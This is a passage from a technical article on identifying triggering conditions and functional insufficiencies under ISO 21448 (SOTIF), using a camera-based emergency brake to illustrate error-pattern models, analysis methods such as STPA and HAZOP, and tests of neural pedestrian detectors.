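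The proportion of missed frames is therefore a poor measure of danger. If a detector misses 7% of frames independently at random, the probability of 21 misses in a row is 0.07²¹, which is effectively zero. Another detector misses only 0.1% of frames, but they all belong to one pedestrian in a thousand whose clothing it never recognises. With the controller that brakes at the first detection, the second detector is far more dangerous. Real misses tend to cluster because clothing and weather stay the same from one frame to the next.

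### Error sequences and patterns in STEAM

Czarnecki and Kuwajima add time to the chain in their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM). They start from the ISO 26262 definition of an error, a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. A hazardous error sequence is a succession of such errors that results from a functional insufficiency and causes hazardous behaviour. Misses in frames 1 to 21 are one such sequence.

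A hazardous error pattern describes a set of these sequences by their timing and magnitude, for example "at least 21 consecutive misses from the moment the pedestrian is detectable". STEAM's matching term for the vehicle is the hazardous behaviour pattern, which specifies how large a deviation from the intended behaviour must be, and when it must occur, to be hazardous in a given scenario. Braking slightly too weakly is a deviation, but it is harmless if the car still stops well short of the obstacle.

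A detector error usually affects braking through a sequence of further errors. A missed detection can cause an error in predicting what a pedestrian will do, which can then cause an error in planning. Only perception has a ground truth against which to count errors. A prediction should reflect the range of plausible futures, so a prediction error might be ruling out that another car will turn. Engineers can judge a plan by its quality or by how far it departs from a desired driving policy.

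STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by two properties: whether they affect the system's input, and whether they influence the step from hazardous behaviour to harm. This produces four quadrants, which apply to the emergency brake with its single camera as follows:

| | Does not influence whether the behaviour leads to harm | Influences whether the behaviour leads to harm |
|---|---|---|
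| **Affects the input** | Quadrant 1: colour of the woman's coat | Quadrant 2: her presence in the lane |
| **Does not affect the input** | Quadrant 4: name of the street | Quadrant 3: friction of the road surface |

Rain belongs in quadrant 2 because it blurs the image and lengthens the stopping distance. The assignment depends on the car's sensors, so friction would move to quadrant 2 in a car that measures it.

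The quadrants help engineers divide up the work. Under Clause 6 of ISO 21448, they judge how severe a failure to brake would be. This requires only quadrants 2 and 3, so they can ignore what the woman is wearing. Under Clause 7, they look for the reasons the car might fail to brake, which also requires quadrant 1. They can leave out quadrant 4.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that triggering conditions always affect the input, though not every condition that affects the input is a trigger. This works for a missed detection but less well for some specification insufficiencies. On a slippery road, the detector's 30 m range requirement is too short even if the camera image is perfect. A team could call the slippery road a trigger under ISO's definition, but in STEAM it belongs in quadrant 3 and cannot be a trigger.

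### Working backwards with MoSAFE

Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that ISO 21448 suggests analysing the system architecture for potential insufficiencies but gives no concrete method. Their method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), starts with the vehicle's behaviour and works back through the elements to the detector. They demonstrate it on an automated speed control that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

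The car should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m behind the vehicle. This takes 15 s, or 150 steps of 0.1 s. The controller continually calculates the braking it needs from the speed v and the distance d,

a = v² / (2(d − 5)),

and can apply up to 8 m/s². The analysts then interrupt the braking at chosen moments. During an interruption, the modelled car behaves as if the road were clear and accelerates at 1 m/s² up to its set speed.

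The shortest interruption that can cause a collision lasts 1.97 s, and elementary mechanics reproduces the figure. Suppose the interruption begins when the car has slowed to speed v, at a distance of v²/2 + 5 m from the vehicle. After T seconds, the car has travelled vT + T²/2 and reached speed v + T, from which it needs (v + T)²/16 m to stop at full braking. It just touches the vehicle if

v²/2 + 5 − vT − T²/2 = (v + T)²/16.

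The smallest T that solves this equation is √(35/9) ≈ 1.97 s, at v ≈ 2.5 m/s. The worst interruption therefore comes near the end of the manoeuvre, when the car is about 8 m from the vehicle and moving at only 9 km/h. Longer interruptions allow more severe collisions, here graded with the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries):

| Total interruption | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
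|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

These are worst cases. In one example from the paper, two interruptions totalling 4 s lead to an impact at 6 m/s, which is only S1, and a single well-timed interruption of 2.39 s has the same effect. The method relies on a theorem, which the paper states without proof, that one continuous interruption can always replace several shorter ones and produce a harder impact.

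Braking too weakly matters much less. If the car brakes 14% less than required throughout, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm, because the controller keeps recalculating and compensates later. Even with a 50% reduction, it overshoots by less than 2 m, which is within the 5 m margin.

The next step is to find the errors inside the system that would cause the dangerous interruptions in braking. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do this with weakest preconditions, a concept from program verification. The weakest precondition for a given output of a component is the largest set of inputs that would produce it. The controller stops braking in exactly those steps in which the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, reports no vehicle. A dangerous pattern of braking interruptions therefore corresponds to the same pattern of missing vehicle reports from the tracker.

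The tracker's exact weakest precondition is hard to write down because the tracker keeps following a known object through a few missed frames, so the analysts use a larger set that is certain to contain it. The tracker can remove misses but never add any, so at least 19 interrupted steps require at least 19 missed detections. Fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames therefore cannot cause a collision through interrupted braking, although 19 scattered misses may also be harmless.

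The backward analysis stops at the detector, because nobody can work out from a neural network's parameters in which images it will miss an object. Engineers have to test the detector to estimate how often the pattern "19 or more misses in 150 frames" occurs under different conditions. They compare the result with an upper limit derived from the acceptance criterion. Combining these rates over the ODD is a separate problem of risk estimation.

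Several inputs can also be wrong at once. For example, the controller brakes too weakly if it underestimates the vehicle's own speed. If dangerous runs of misses and dangerous speed errors are both rare and occur independently, the probability of hazardous braking is roughly the sum of their probabilities. For redundant sensors, the analysis accounts for a multiple-point insufficiency by using a pattern that covers both sensors, such as simultaneous misses by camera and lidar.

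### Checking the method in a simulator

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared these predictions with the behaviour of WISE-ADS, a complete automated driving system with a lidar-based neural detector, running in a detailed vehicle simulator. They set the model's parameters to match this car, which needed at most 56 frames to stop without interruptions. The model predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe, and the tracker bridges another 9 once it has detected the vehicle, so the predicted safe limit was 16 missed frames.

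They then removed the vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, starting at the moment the model predicted to be the worst, and ran each case 100 times. No runs ended in a collision with 23 missed frames, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The limit was higher than predicted, mainly because the model assumed maximum acceleration during an interruption, which did not occur. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, and they argue that a search using random error sequences would probably have needed orders of magnitude more.

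The prediction was conservative, and the rise in collision rate from 0% to 100% within four frames supports the idea of a threshold. But zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a collision probability of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The simulations also tested only one moment of interruption, chosen using the model. The two researchers still use 24 misses in 56 frames as the hazardous pattern in their safety argument, which is less conservative than the model's limit and depends on the simulation being correct.

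The paper applies the approach to six scenarios, including a slower vehicle merging ahead and a failure to yield at a stop sign, but not to steering errors. The approach also requires elements with understandable interfaces. In a system made up mainly of neural networks that pass internal numerical representations to each other, there may be no signal that means "no vehicle ahead" for the backward derivation to identify.

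### What counts as "the" trigger

Many misses require several conditions at once. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a clearly visible pedestrian a score of 0.91. Low sun, dark clothing and partial occlusion by a parked car each lower the score to between 0.74 and 0.80 on their own. Any two of them lower it to between 0.59 and 0.66, and all three lower it to 0.43, so the detector misses the pedestrian. A team that records "low sun" as the trigger and tests low sun alone will not reproduce the miss.

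The wording of the 2022 edition allows the three conditions to be described as three triggers or as one. The standard refers to "one or more triggering conditions" activating an insufficiency, which suggests three triggers. A note adds that multiple conditions can develop gradually. Its remark that misuse can be part of a triggering condition suggests a single trigger with several parts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also describe the trigger of a missed detection as a combination, which includes the missed object itself. The single-trigger reading is more useful here because it shows that the three conditions must occur together.

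A natural test is to remove one condition at a time and see whether the detector then finds the pedestrian. In this example, the test identifies all three conditions as necessary. The test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. If the glare and the van in front of her would each hide her on their own, the detector still misses her when either one is removed, so the test identifies neither.

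With a neural network, it may be impossible to name the trigger. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a miss can depend on an object's surroundings, on noise or on a general appearance that is hard to describe. It may also be impossible to produce an image that differs from the original in only one condition. ISO does not name the trigger in its own example, in which an emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. It describes the triggering condition only as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification". In the 2019 specification, ISO also defined an "erroneous pattern", an input that can trigger unintended behaviour. This term suited unexplained misses better, but the 2022 edition no longer defines it.

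Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that engineers do not have to identify triggers to assure safety. Engineers can instead divide the conditions that affect the input into classes and measure how often the hazardous error pattern occurs in each. Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that knowing the cause helps engineers correct an insufficiency and strengthens the safety argument, and that lists of common triggers can help them choose the classes.

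A failure rate measured for a class of conditions holds on the road as long as the mix of conditions within the class is the same there. Suppose a class covers pedestrians at dusk, and 100 of its 10,000 test approaches combine low sun, dark clothing and occlusion. If the car fails to brake in 40 of those and in no others, the failure rate is 0.4% for the class but 40% for the combination. On a street that faces the setting sun, with parked vans along the kerb, the combination might occur in one approach in ten, which would raise the failure rate to 4%. An engineer could predict this increase from knowing the trigger but not from the class average alone.

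## Finding triggering conditions by engineering analysis

Engineers have to identify conditions such as low sun or a wet windscreen before they can measure how often a detector fails in them. ISO 21448 places this work in Clause 7. Most of it is desk work based on the specification, the system architecture and experience from earlier projects, so it can start before a prototype exists.

### Clause 7 and its methods

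Under Clause 7, engineers first look for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then estimate whether the system's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. The 2022 edition has separate guidance for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for misuse. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the critical triggering conditions found at this stage are the basis for design improvements and verification.

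The standard lists methods for the search. Five of them can be applied to the emergency brake as follows:

- **Requirements:** The team checks whether a required detection range of 30 m is enough on a wet road.
- **ODD, use cases and scenarios:** The team goes through the permitted roads, speeds and weather and looks for combinations that could defeat the camera or the detector.
- **Functional dependencies:** The team examines what each element needs from the others, such as a correctly exposed image for the detector.
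- **Common triggering conditions:** The team starts from conditions that have troubled similar systems, such as fog, glare and dirt on the lens.
- **Field experience and lessons learnt:** The team reads accident reports, customer complaints and test-drive records from earlier models.

Other methods on the list cover boundary values, the system architecture, algorithms and their outputs, interfaces, and actuators. The annexes give more detailed guidance. Those in the 2021 draft include an example of constructing scenario factors, adapted versions of established safety analyses, and an application of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control.

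### Two directions of search

A team can start from a known weakness and look for scenes that expose it. If the detector recognises people poorly when they cover few pixels, the team looks for scenes where pedestrians appear small, such as a child at the far end of the braking distance. The team can also start from a scene and look for weaknesses it might expose. Rain under street lamps puts drops on the windscreen, produces reflections that resemble legs, and lengthens the stopping distance, so it could affect the camera, the detector and the required detection range.

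Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, find both kinds of method in Clause 7 of ISO 21448. They also distinguish inductive analyses, which reason forwards from causes to effects on the vehicle, from deductive ones, which reason backwards from hazards to causes. They say the standard mainly outlines the inductive approach, and object that this approach starts from triggering conditions that are already known and so does little to find new ones.

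Reasoning backwards has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the initial list of hazardous behaviours. If the emergency-brake team lists "the car does not brake" but forgets "the car brakes and then releases the brakes", it may never look for conditions in which the detector detects a pedestrian and then stops detecting her. Graubohm and colleagues consider listing these behaviours critical because an omission carries through the whole analysis.

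### A worked case: a planner without machine learning

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, by Mirko Conrad and Georg Schildbach, applies Clause 7 to a trajectory planner for motorway driving. The planner is not learned. It uses model predictive control, which means that every 50 ms it calculates the best course for the next 6 s from a written model of the car, and then starts again with new data. Its calculation has the form

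minimise Σ cost(x_t, u_t), subject to x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) and x_t ∈ X_t,

over 120 time steps. Here x_t is the state of the car (its position, heading and motion), u_t the steering and drive commands, f the vehicle model and X_t the set of permitted states. The cost rewards progress and penalises leaving the lane centre, approaching obstacles and abrupt commands. The permitted states exclude collisions, breaches of traffic rules and tyre forces for which the model does not hold.

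Conrad and Schildbach treat the planner as an "element out of context". They develop it without a particular car in mind and write down their assumptions about the rest of the vehicle, which the car manufacturer must later check. One assumption is that the planner receives a complete list of nearby moving objects. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover missed pedestrians or the neural network that fails to detect them.

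They judged ten of the standard's methods relevant and applied six. They also brainstormed about the environment and location, an item from the standard's separate list for planners. They did not pursue the analyses of requirements, field experience, interfaces or actuators. The result was 40 numbered triggering conditions, many with variants, and 14 numbered insufficiencies. The table gives one example per method:

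| Method | Triggering condition | Potential insufficiency | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD, use cases and scenarios | Traffic jam | The planner cannot make room for a rescue lane. | A special driving mode |
| System architecture | Side wind on a bridge | The planner and the controller that follows its course may make the car oscillate. | Leave the first 200 ms of the previous course unchanged |
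| Functional dependencies | Wild boar on the road | The planner finds no collision-free course, or not in time. | Only roads with game fences; more computing time |
| Algorithms and outputs | Very uneven load | The vehicle model describes the car poorly. | Simulation, possibly a better model |
| Boundary values | Lowest friction with the least stiff front tyres | The car cannot follow the planned course. | Simulation |
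| Common triggering conditions | Dirty lane markings | Possibly none in the planner itself | Simulation |
| Environment and location | Oversized vehicle ahead | The planner chooses an unusual or dangerous manoeuvre. | A special driving mode |

Several of the insufficiencies follow from the planner's formulas. For example, the planner must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead, so if a faster car cuts in closer than that, the planner has no permitted solution, even though the gap is already growing. Conrad and Schildbach propose relaxing the minimum distance when the vehicle ahead is faster.

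The 6 s horizon is another example. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a stops within the horizon only if v ≤ 6a, so the paper proposes 6a as the maximum speed. The original ODD allowed 130 km/h and a friction coefficient as low as 0.15. At that friction, the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², which gives a limit of about 32 km/h. Stopping from 130 km/h within the horizon would require 6 m/s². The 6a limit is cautious for a stationary obstacle that first appears 6 s ahead, because the car has 6v metres in which to stop and needs v²/(2a), so v ≤ 12a would be enough. Even this limit is only about 64 km/h at the lowest friction, so the original ODD was too wide by either calculation.

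Conrad and Schildbach also propose a backup planner with a different numerical solver, logic for switching between the two planners, and several special driving modes. They raise the minimum temperature in the ODD from −20 °C to +4 °C to exclude snow and ice. Some of these changes have drawbacks. For example, leaving the first 200 ms of a course unchanged delays the planner's reaction, and at 130 km/h the car travels 7.2 m in that time. They argue that the planner still reacts faster than an average human driver, who needs 600 to 1,000 ms.

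Conrad and Schildbach did not measure the effect of any of these changes. They leave an extensive simulation study to future work and describe the boundary-value findings as potential until such a study confirms them. Their paper shows that the methods produce a detailed list and a revised design, but not how many real hazards the list missed, how many of its entries are harmless, or how much safer the new design is.

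The planner's solver sometimes fails to find a course although one may exist, because of unpredictable numerical problems. Conrad and Schildbach know of no specific triggering condition for this insufficiency. Engineers cannot predict which traffic situation will cause the failure even though the planner's equations are fully written down, and this difficulty is normal for neural detectors.

### Guide words

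In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, analysts state the intention of each part of a design and then use a fixed set of words, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "other than" and "late", to consider deviations from it. The pedestrian detector might be intended to report every person in the lane once, at the correct distance, in every image. "No" then means a missed person, "less" means a distance that is too short, and "other than" means a pedestrian reported as a litter bin.

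Analysts can apply the same words to the scene. "Less light" suggests an unlit crossing, "more reflections" a wet road, and "part of a person" someone half hidden by a parked car. The words make it harder to skip a category, but analysts still have to supply the parameters. They will consider light and reflections because they know how cameras work, and are unlikely to consider whether the brickwork behind a pedestrian is more regular.

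Researchers have adapted the method to computer vision. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), a paper on safety-critical perception, cites CV-HAZOP, a 2015 conference paper on validating test data for computer vision. Even before the detector exists, a team can check its test images against a list of deviations and note which entries have no example. If no image contains a half-hidden person in the rain, the test does not measure how the detector handles that case.

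*Vision Checklist* (Du, 2022) proposes a checklist of changes to existing images, such as dropping patches or varying texture and colour. The software makes these changes and reports to designers how well the model performs on the altered images. The emergency-brake team could use it to darken coats in its test images. However, this tests the finished model rather than analysing the street, and an altered colour only roughly approximates wet black wool under a sodium lamp.

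### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA starts from losses and hazards, which the team must already know. The analysts draw the system as a control structure in which controllers send commands to actuators and receive feedback from sensors. They then look for unsafe control actions using four guide phrases: a command is missing, is wrong, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they write loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could arise and cause harm.

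Graubohm and colleagues applied STPA to a Level 4 vehicle and one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian. They added a last step in which the analysts name triggering conditions for each loss scenario and the functional insufficiency that links the two. The numbers developed as follows:

1. They identified two hazardous behaviours: the car does not stop for a pedestrian in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards a pedestrian nearby.
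2. They found 14 unsafe control actions and kept 12, setting aside two that involved errors by a remote human operator.
3. From these 12 they wrote 103 loss scenarios. For a pedestrian in the lane, they distinguished someone who had been there for some time from someone who had just stepped into it.
4. They removed 48 scenarios with causes such as failed control units or communication networks, which belong to ISO 26262. This left 55.
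5. They linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions.

In one chain, the triggering condition is low sun, and the insufficiency is that the sensors are not robust enough against glare. The perception system therefore supplies false information, and the car reacts too late to a person. Some triggering conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios to as many as 14 triggering conditions. A team therefore needs to record the links so that it can find every affected scenario when it changes a sensor. Graubohm and colleagues tried two existing software tools for STPA, found neither suitable for this, and used their own tables.

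Graubohm and colleagues disagree with an earlier criticism that STPA leads to random brainstorming. They argue that analysts look for causes of specific unsafe control actions. This defence is convincing for the 103 scenarios, which come from combining guide phrases with the control structure. It is less convincing for the 18 triggering conditions, which they chose to cover the main dimensions and deliberately kept coarse. For example, they use one category for rain, whereas ISO's annex distinguishes several kinds of precipitation. They could link low sun to late braking because they already knew that low sun dazzles cameras.

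For software controllers, STPA normally separates errors in the control algorithm from deficiencies in the controller's internal model of the world. This distinction seemed unnecessary to Graubohm and colleagues when they sorted their scenarios, because they could not tell the possible causes apart. They suggest that omitting it could make the analysis more efficient. Their example covered a single hazard, and they conclude that it remains open how to check an STPA's thoroughness and whether the method can be scaled up.

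ISO's STPA example in Annex B.4 ends with "causal factors". According to Graubohm and colleagues, these can be triggering conditions, functional insufficiencies or output insufficiencies, and the example does not separate them. A team that copies this format would have to sort the factors before using them as test conditions.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and divides it into causes, using OR where any one cause is enough and AND where several must coincide. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar technique, cause tree analysis, to a Level 2 function that allows hands-free driving. The function should be available only inside its ODD, and learned perception software helps determine whether the car is inside it. If the software wrongly classifies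 a road as suitable, drivers may take their hands off the wheel when they need to steer.

The ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard "quality management", which imposes no special safety requirements. The SOTIF analysis nevertheless identified a hazard with severity class S2 (severe injuries) and controllability class C2 (normally controllable by drivers). The cause tree traces it to a latent learning problem. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore require diverse ways of sensing whether the car is inside its ODD. They assumed, rather than measured, that the remaining risk was too high, so the example shows how one analysis can find a hazard that the other misses, but not how large the risk is.

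Fault trees suit triggering conditions that act together. For the emergency brake, the top event could be "no braking for a pedestrian in the lane". Dense fog might be sufficient on its own and would go under an OR gate. Low sun, dark clothing and partial occlusion would go together under an AND gate if, as in the example in the previous section, the detector misses the pedestrian only when all three coincide. Each minimal cut set, a smallest combination sufficient for the top event, gives the team a scenario to test.

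Engineers can often derive an AND gate in the tree from a planner's equations, but for a neural detector they have to find it by measurement. Nobody could have put low sun, dark clothing and occlusion under an AND gate without running the detector. The analysis also stops at "latent learning problem", which names a kind of cause without identifying the images concerned.

### Scenario ontologies

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, which a computer can combine into scenarios. In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) builds an ontology that links scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres. A software tool uses it to generate triggering conditions automatically.

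Wan holds that there is no mature methodology for systematically identifying triggering conditions. Wan is proposing a new method and so has a reason to think poorly of the old ones, but the other studies give the claim some support. Graubohm and colleagues had to extend STPA before it produced triggering conditions, and Conrad and Schildbach had to interpret techniques that the standard describes only in very general terms.

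Automatic combination produces very large lists. Suppose an ontology for the emergency brake has six kinds of weather, four of lighting, five of clothing, four degrees of occlusion and five distances. That gives 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 2,400 scenes before anyone adds the car's speed, the background or the pedestrian's posture. Conrad and Schildbach had the same problem with their boundary values, so they considered only pairs of extreme values and left most other parameters at their usual settings. Doing this for the emergency brake would leave 163 scenes, but it would remove the scene with low sun, dark clothing and occlusion, in which the detector fails only because all three coincide.

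### The methods applied to the emergency brake

A first pass by the emergency-brake team might produce the following entries. All of them are potential until a test or calculation confirms them.

| Method | Potential triggering condition | Potential insufficiency | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Wet road at 60 km/h | The required detection range of 30 m is too short. | Calculate the stopping distance |
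| ODD and scenarios | Dark coat in the rain under a street lamp | The detector has learned from too few such images. | Collect images and test |
| Functional dependencies | Low sun at the exit of an underpass | The camera overexposes several images in a row. | Count the lost images |
| Field experience | Pedestrian under an umbrella | The detector relies too much on seeing a head. | Test with and without umbrellas |
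| HAZOP, "part of" | Person half hidden by a parked car | The detector gives partly visible people low scores. | Test by degree of occlusion |
| STPA, "too late" | Person walking in and out of lamplight | The controller waits for three detections in a row. | Simulate interrupted detections |

Engineers can check the wet road by calculation and the controller's rule with a simple simulation, because engineers wrote both requirements. They can measure camera exposure without the detector. The remaining three entries concern what the network has learned, so the analysis can only suggest where to test. The umbrella row's explanation, that the detector relies on heads, is a guess that sounds plausible to a human. The network might instead miss these people because umbrellas resemble café parasols, or for a reason that can't be described in everyday terms.

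### Conditions that analysts would not name

Engineers can list fog, glare and rain as triggering conditions because physics explains how they degrade an image. A network's weaknesses also depend on its training images. If pedestrians in the training set rarely stood in front of a certain type of patterned shop shutter, the detector might give people in front of such shutters low scores even in perfect light. An expert in optics would have no reason to list those shutters as a triggering condition.

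The first difficulty is that learned components are hard to specify. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, report the view that engineers can fully specify a perception system only by defining its training set, and that perception tests are therefore incomplete in general. Analyzing requirements reveals little if the main requirement is "find the pedestrians", and the other methods have the same problem when they reach the network. The backward derivation in MoSAFE also stops at the detector.

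Analysts can check their lists of triggering conditions against recorded data. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, a Bosch study by Adee (2023), experts first draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which others. The probabilities in the network come from data. Adee then uses p-value tests to look for scenes that the network does not explain. Experts examine these scenes, add potential new triggering conditions to the network and test again. The case study uses real-world lidar data.

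This invented example shows how such a test can reveal a gap. Suppose the experts' diagram puts the probability of missing a pedestrian in light rain at 2%, which means about 10 misses in 500 separate encounters, but the car missed 25. If the diagram were right, 25 or more misses would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such samples, so the diagram probably omits something. The experts find that a lorry was throwing up spray in most of the 25 cases, so they add spray to the diagram and repeat the test.

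Unlike the planner and STPA studies, this procedure corrects a list with evidence that the analysts did not choose. It still depends on people to name the new condition. Experts can recognise spray, but they may look at pictures of 25 missed pedestrians in front of patterned shutters and see nothing unusual. The procedure also cannot add a condition that is absent from the test fleet's recordings.

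## Finding triggering conditions by testing a neural network

Once a trained detector exists, the emergency-brake team can run it and look for triggering conditions in its mistakes, including conditions that no analyst would have listed. There are five main ways to do this:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled corruption | Labelled images and a formula for a disturbance such as fog | Miss rate at each strength of the disturbance |
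| Search in simulation | A simulator, permitted ranges for the scene and a score to minimise | Scenes in which the detector misses a pedestrian |
| Subgroup discovery | Labelled images and the detector's output for each | Groups of images with a high miss rate, sometimes described in words |
| Out-of-distribution detection | The trained network and new recordings | Recordings unlike the training images |
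| Field data | Crash reports and vehicle logs | Conditions that were present in real accidents |

Some of these methods only find conditions that accompany misses, so the team needs a further test to establish which conditions cause them.

### Corrupting images in a controlled way

The team takes test images that people have already labelled, adds a disturbance of known strength, and runs the detector on both versions. The labels remain valid because everyone in the image stays in the same place. For fog, a standard formula from optics gives the new brightness of each pixel:

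I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)),

where J is the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. The team needs a distance for every pixel, which a lidar can supply.

Suppose visibility is 100 m, meaning that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance. Then β is about 0.03 per metre, and a person 30 m away keeps e^(−0.9), or 41%, of her contrast. If her coat differs from the road behind her by 38 of the camera's 255 brightness steps in clear air, it differs by about 16 at this visibility.

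A test on 1,000 pedestrians might give these invented results:

| Visibility | Missed | Newly missed | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 | – | – |
| 200 m | 52 | 20 | 8 |
| 100 m | 120 | 95 | 15 |
| 50 m | 410 | 380 | 10 |

The miss rate rises steeply below 200 m. Fog is outside the emergency brake's ODD, but the team can use the curve to decide how early the car must recognise fog and warn the driver. Fog does not make people easier to see, so the 15 pedestrians whom the detector finds only in fog (last column) probably scored just below the threshold in clear air, and almost any change to the image could have raised their scores above it.

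Long runs of misses are the main danger, so the team should apply the same fog to a whole recorded sequence and count consecutive misses, rather than disturb each frame separately.

The formula is also only an approximation, because it leaves out the halo around a street lamp and the film of water on the windscreen. Glare is harder to simulate, because a white patch painted over an image does not reproduce an overloaded sensor or reflections between the lenses. At 50 m visibility, people may not be able to see some of the pedestrians either. The team can ask people to label the foggy images again to separate the limits of the camera from the weaknesses of the network.

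Corruption tests measure the effect of a condition precisely, but someone has to choose the condition first. Analysts already know to consider common ones such as fog, blur and glare.

### Searching a simulator for misses

In a simulator, a program can choose the scenes within ranges the team sets for the pedestrian's clothing, position and speed, and for the light, weather and parked cars. The program runs a scene, reads a score such as the detector's highest confidence for the pedestrian, changes the scene, and keeps the changes that lower the score.

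Trying every combination of parameter values takes too long. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 scenes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulations averaged 54 seconds per run on one desktop computer, and at that rate 100,000 runs would take about 62 days.

In the earlier example, the detector misses a pedestrian only when low sun, dark clothing and partial occlusion coincide. Suppose the team can switch ten conditions on or off, including these three, and the other seven have no effect. The search program first tries each condition alone and keeps the one that lowers the score most, from 0.91 to about 0.74. It then tries each of the remaining nine together with that one, which brings the lowest score to about 0.6, and finds the miss at 0.43 in the next round. This takes 1 + 10 + 9 + 8 = 28 runs, compared with 1,024 for all combinations.

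The search works because the score is graded. If the program recorded only "found" or "missed", all the conditions would score the same in the first two rounds, and it would have no basis for choosing between them. The search would also fail if two conditions had no effect alone but caused a miss together. Evolutionary algorithms, which keep and recombine many scenes at once, are less likely to fail this way. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores and also tries scenes where the model is uncertain, has the same advantage. Neither method is guaranteed to find every trigger.

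A search may find very rare scenes, because the program looks for low scores and ignores how often a scene occurs. Without limits, it can produce a pedestrian in black standing motionless in front of a black wall at the edge of the image, so the team has to restrict the search to plausible scenes within the ODD. Regulators also direct tests towards difficult scenes. Hoss and colleagues describe a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that calls for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the minimum field of view. The assessors choose and vary the exact parameters.

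#### From the simulator to the road

A miss in simulation can be caused by the simulator. If it draws wet cloth too smoothly, the detector may miss a pedestrian it would have found on a real street. A simulator can also fail to reveal real misses. If it does not model reflections in the lens, it cannot produce the misses they cause. Hoss and colleagues write that simulation can substantially reduce real-world testing for the parts of a car that are mostly software, but they consider real-world tests pivotal for perception because the interaction between sensors and their surroundings is hard to replicate.

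Triggers that depend on geometry and timing probably transfer better from simulation to the road than those that depend on appearance. A van hides a child the same way in a simulator as on a street, but the look of a wet black coat under a lamp depends on how the simulator calculates light. Czarnecki and Kuwajima deleted detections from the output of their simulated car, so their result depends on the car's simulated motion and control but hardly on whether the images looked real.

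The team can measure how well simulated results transfer to reality by re-enacting scenes with a dummy on a closed road, using a reference such as a second set of sensors to record the dummy's true position. Suppose the team re-enacts 20 scenes in which the detector missed the pedestrian in simulation and 20 in which it found her. On the closed road, the detector misses the dummy in 12 of the first group and 3 of the second. The simulator is then a useful guide, because real misses are four times as common in the scenes where the detector also missed in simulation. But 8 of the 20 simulated misses do not recur on the road, and the simulation did not predict 3 of the real misses.

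Hoss and colleagues also report an argument, made in an NHTSA framework for testing automated driving, that tests should measure the perception software's output as well as the car's behavior. A car may stop in front of the dummy after detecting it at 40 m or at 27 m, and only the detector's output shows how close the test came to a collision.

### Groups of images with many misses

Subgroup discovery searches a large labelled test set for groups of images on which the detector performs unusually badly. In the simplest version, each image has tags such as "rain" or "dusk", and a program calculates the miss rate for every tag and combination of tags.

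When a team tests a detector under many combinations of conditions, some combinations will show poor results by chance. The previous section's list of weather, lighting, clothing, occlusion and distance has 2,400 combinations. Even if the detector were equally good in all of them, a statistical test at the 5% level would flag up to about 120. The team can divide its images into two halves, test every combination on the first half, and retest the flagged ones on the second. About 6 of the 120 false alarms would be flagged again.

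Tags can reveal only what somebody decided to tag. Newer methods do without them by using a network that has learned from images together with their captions. This network converts an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, and an image ends up close to the phrases that fit it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The program cuts out the area around each labelled pedestrian and converts it into numbers.
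2. It groups pedestrians whose numbers are similar and calculates the miss rate of each group.
3. For each group with a high miss rate, it looks for phrases that fit the group's images better than the rest of the test set. Alternatively, a language model compares captions of the missed and the detected pedestrians and proposes a difference.
4. The team collects new images that match the phrase and measures the miss rate again.

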